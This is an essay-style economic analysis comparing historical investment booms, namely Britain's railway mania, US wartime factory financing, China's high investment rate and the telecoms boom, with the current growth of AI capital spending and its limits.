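The new railway lines earned much less than investors had hoped. Revenue per mile fell by 27% between 1845 and 1848. By 1850, dividends on ordinary shares averaged 1.83%, less than government bonds paid, according to Odlyzko's *The railway mania of the 1860s and financial innovation* (2024). But companies kept building, because even a disappointing line earned more than an unfinished one. Railway investment in 1850 was still as high as in 1845. When spending can't be recovered, investors may hesitate to start a project, but they also have a reason to finish one after losing confidence in it.

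The railways eventually found more customers. Their yearly revenue, before running costs, rose from 5.2% of invested capital in 1850 to 7.6% in 1860. Many of the lines were therefore useful but built too early, though the later revenue did little to help the original shareholders.

After the crash, railway investment stayed around £10 million a year through the 1850s. Investors avoided ordinary shares but still bought bonds and preference shares, which had a prior claim on profits and had kept paying about 5%. In the 1860s, promoters used these safer-looking securities to finance another boom and hid how much the companies were borrowing. The network grew by half, and investors lost heavily again in 1866 and 1867. The first crash made investors more cautious for more than a decade, but they still took risks they didn't recognize.

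### US factories in the Second World War

In May 1940, President Franklin Roosevelt called for enough factories to build 50,000 military planes a year. The government's Reconstruction Finance Corporation then offered the aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright a loan for the full cost of an engine plant, at 3% interest and repayable only from sales to the military. Curtiss-Wright turned it down, according to American Affairs' *When the Government Owned Factories*. Aircraft companies feared that orders would stop before new plants had paid for themselves, and a legal cap on profits made the terms less attractive. Machine tool makers were also wary, because the government had abruptly canceled their contracts after the First World War.

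The government responded by creating the Defense Plant Corporation in August 1940. The corporation paid for factories, kept ownership and leased them to private companies, which could buy them after the war. The government thus took on the risk that nobody would need a factory in peacetime, while the company leasing it bore the risk of running it badly. The corporation also promised to buy machine tools before factories had ordered them, and paid 30% in advance. These orders covered nearly half of the machine tools made in the United States from 1941 to 1945.

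So the institution changed first, and it worked without making companies more willing to take risks. Two schemes that relied more on private money achieved less. Under one, the government repaid the cost of a plant over 60 months, but lenders couldn't be sure the government would approve the spending until the plant was finished. The other let companies deduct the cost of a plant from their taxable income over five years instead of about twenty. It covered $6.5 billion of investment, mostly in small projects. Hans Klagsbrunn, one of the corporation's lawyers, argued that the tax break shortened the period of risk but didn't remove the risk.

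The Defense Plant Corporation financed about 2,300 facilities worth $9.2 billion, a little over a third of the roughly $25 billion spent on industrial facilities. American Affairs puts the corporation's share of new industrial capacity at two-thirds, but that appears to be the share of all government agencies together. In the First World War, the government directly financed only about a tenth of new facilities.

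The government both sped up and redirected investment in the industries it chose. Aluminum capacity grew almost eightfold within four years, and the corporation's 51 synthetic rubber plants created a large new industry. In the economy as a whole, the government mostly redirected investment. US Commerce Department estimates show that business capital, including government-owned factories, grew by 20% from 1940 to 1945, or 3.8% a year. The rate is closer to 3% after allowing for the extra wear from wartime use. Privately owned capital shrank by about 5%, as companies struggled to get materials and replacement parts.

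By the official count, total investment rose from 17.5% of US output in 1940 to 22% in 1943. But most of the 1943 investment was in planes, ships and other weapons, which can't be used to produce other goods. Without them, investment that year was under a tenth of output.

Output grew much faster than capital partly because factories ran longer hours. In the metal-products industries, plant use in 1943 was nearly twice its prewar level. The War Production Board estimated that longer hours contributed almost as much to the wartime rise in industrial output as new factories did. This supports Binder's view that running plants day and night matters a great deal, although an economy can make that change only once.

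The war also shows that the speed of investment depends heavily on how an institution makes decisions. The corporation's staff used standard leases and aimed to act on each request within 24 hours. But when the military needed more aluminum in 1941, Jesse Jones, who controlled the corporation's funding, took over the negotiations. Less than a tenth of the new capacity was ready when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. Speed also had drawbacks. Auditors later criticized the corporation for disregarding expense and found that it didn't know exactly how much it had invested in each plant.

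Economists disagree about what the factories were worth after the war. In 1946, the prevailing view was that about two-thirds of government-owned war plants would not suit peacetime production. The recorded value of government-owned, privately run capital fell by about 60% between 1945 and 1949, partly because the government sold factories for less than they had cost. But *Was the Arsenal of Democracy an Engine of Mobility?* (Garin and Rothbaum 2020) compares counties that received large war plants with similar counties that didn't. Manufacturing employment rose by 30% and production wages by 10% in the counties with plants, and both were still higher in 2000.

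Some of those gains may have come at the expense of other counties, so the comparison can't show how much the whole country gained. The plants probably had lasting value, but less than the government paid for them. A government trying to win a war could accept that, but private investors would have counted it as a loss.

### China's high investment rate

China has kept its investment rate high for much longer than a wartime government could. Investment peaked at 46.6% of output in 2011 and was still 40.5% in 2024, according to CEIC's *China Investment*. In *China's Investment Rate*, Holz (2015) credits investment with much of the country's growth, which averaged close to 10% a year for almost four decades.

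The return on that investment has fallen. Roach finds in *China's Economic Ascendancy?* that capital per unit of output doubled between 2002 and 2019. If output grew by 7% to 9% a year, capital must have grown by about 11% to 14%. Growth that fast is hard to sustain under the accumulation rule. With investment at 45% of output and 5% depreciation, capital grows by 17.5% a year when it is worth twice yearly output, but by only 6.3% when it is worth four times as much as yearly output.

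Individual investors' attitudes to risk explain less of this surge, because the state directed much of the investment. The state probably also raised total investment at the expense of consumption. The Chinese economist Wang Xiaolu argues in *Why More Stimulus Has Meant Weaker Demand in China* that prolonged reliance on state-directed investment has left household consumption unusually low.

Pettis (2026), in *Is China's High-Quality Investment Output Economically Viable?*, argues that China's technology and excellent infrastructure don't prove its investment was worthwhile, because many earlier countries also made rapid progress while overinvesting. Roach is more optimistic, because China still has much less capital per worker than rich countries. He adds that roads and cheap housing in a developing country often benefit society more than their financial returns suggest. But he agrees that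 China built too much housing and that its state-owned companies use capital inefficiently.

These views are compatible, since a country can need more capital and still build the wrong kinds. The overall return is hard to judge because the data are uncertain. Rhodium Group's *China's Economy* estimates that output grew by 2.5% to 3% in 2025, about half the official rate. One official series shows investment between July and November down 11% from a year earlier, but China's national accounts show no such fall.

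### The US telecoms boom

*Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) dates the start of the telecoms boom to 1997, after changes in regulation and technology. Forecasts for the industry then proved badly wrong. *What investment patterns across equipment and industries tell us* concludes that overly optimistic profit expectations probably caused the unsustainable jump in spending in 2000. The bust began that year, and bankruptcies followed, including WorldCom's in 2002.

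The telecoms boom was small compared with Britain's railway boom. Slok's *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast* (2026) estimates that telecoms investment peaked at 1.2% of output, while Wachter and Wachter estimate about 1.5%. Private investors supplied the money and took the losses.

Companies may also have built less surplus cable than people usually assume. *Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001* separates the long-distance fiber routes that companies owned from those they leased or swapped. It finds signs of excessive expansion only when it includes the leased and swapped routes. This suggests companies didn't lay too much cable just to get ahead of rivals, though they could still have misjudged demand.

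### AI capital and the whole capital stock

As a share of output, AI spending has already passed spending in the telecoms boom but not in the railway boom. Wachter and Wachter put the five largest spenders' total at 1.2% of US output in 2025, 2.4% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027, though some of that money goes to projects abroad. By comparison, US housing investment reached 6.6% of output in 2005, according to Slok.

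The stock of AI capital is growing faster than railway capital did even in 1846. With Wachter and Wachter's figures and 25% depreciation, it grows by 30% in 2025, 59% in 2026 and 51% in 2027. But it was worth only about $900 billion at the start of 2026. If all US capital is worth 2.5 times yearly output, as Jones and Tonetti assume, AI capital was about 1% of the total, and its 59% growth adds about 0.7 percentage points to the growth of the whole stock.

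The net effect is smaller still if AI takes chips, electricity or money from other projects. AI's share of US private investment rises from 3.3% in 2022 to about 14% in 2026. Wachter and Wachter cite an estimate that companies' investment in equipment would have shrunk in late 2025 without AI. AI could have displaced other investment, or other industries may have had fewer reasons to invest. In 1840s Britain, by contrast, other investment grew strongly alongside the railways.

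AI capital can grow this fast partly because it is still small. Growth of 50% a year with 25% depreciation requires yearly investment equal to 75% of the existing stock. At the end of 2027, the stock would equal about 7% of yearly output, so another year of 50% growth would require investing about 5% of output. If that pace continued, the stock would reach half of yearly output in a little over five years. Growing it by another 50% would then require investing 37.5% of output in a year, nearly as much as China now invests in everything.

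The present growth rate therefore can't last far into the 2030s unless AI greatly raises output or people consume much less. But computing power could keep growing faster than the value of the chips if each dollar buys more of it.

Railway capital started from a larger base, growing from about 15% of yearly output in 1843 to 46% by 1850. Railways built ahead of demand could also still be useful when customers came years later, but AI chips lose their value too quickly to sit idle that long.

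*Progress and peril* (2026), a report from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, compares AI with the canal, railway, 1920s electrification and dot-com booms. All four attracted more money than their returns justified and ended in recession. But booms often become famous because they ended badly, so these examples probably overstate how likely such a slump is. Britain's railway boom of the 1830s gets less attention, and it eventually paid its investors above-market returns.

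*Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) studies a different set of six booms, including Australian mining and Japanese commercial property. On average, economic growth was more than one percentage point lower in the year after a boom ended, and the paper finds little evidence that investment booms raise growth in the following years. It also describes AI investment as fairly small by historical standards, but its data are from mid-2025, before much of the recent increase.

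Competition may make overinvestment more likely. *The AI investment race* (2026) models companies competing for a few dominant positions and estimates that they invest about 50% more than is efficient. In the model, a larger boom leads to a deeper bust, especially when companies borrow heavily. The estimate depends on the assumption that a few winners take most of the market, whereas Amodei expects three or four AI companies to share it.

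### All of these surges needed workers

The investment surges in Britain, the United States and China all relied on human workers, so they can't show how fast capital would grow if machines replaced workers. British railway builders did almost all the work by hand, and American factories competed for scarce workers in the Second World War. In China, each worker now has far more machinery than in 2002, and the resulting diminishing returns slowed growth. Diminishing returns would be much weaker in a fully automated economy, but poor demand forecasts and heavy losses could end a surge whether or not it needed workers.

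The cases are better evidence about how much people can invest. Private investors helped raise Britain's investment rate from 6% to 15% of output in four years with almost no public money, and China's state-directed system invested 46.6% of output at its peak. At that rate and 5% depreciation, capital would grow by 10.5% a year with an output-capital ratio of 1/3, and by 26% with a ratio of 2/3. Even 26% is less than half the von Neumann growth rate for the same economy.
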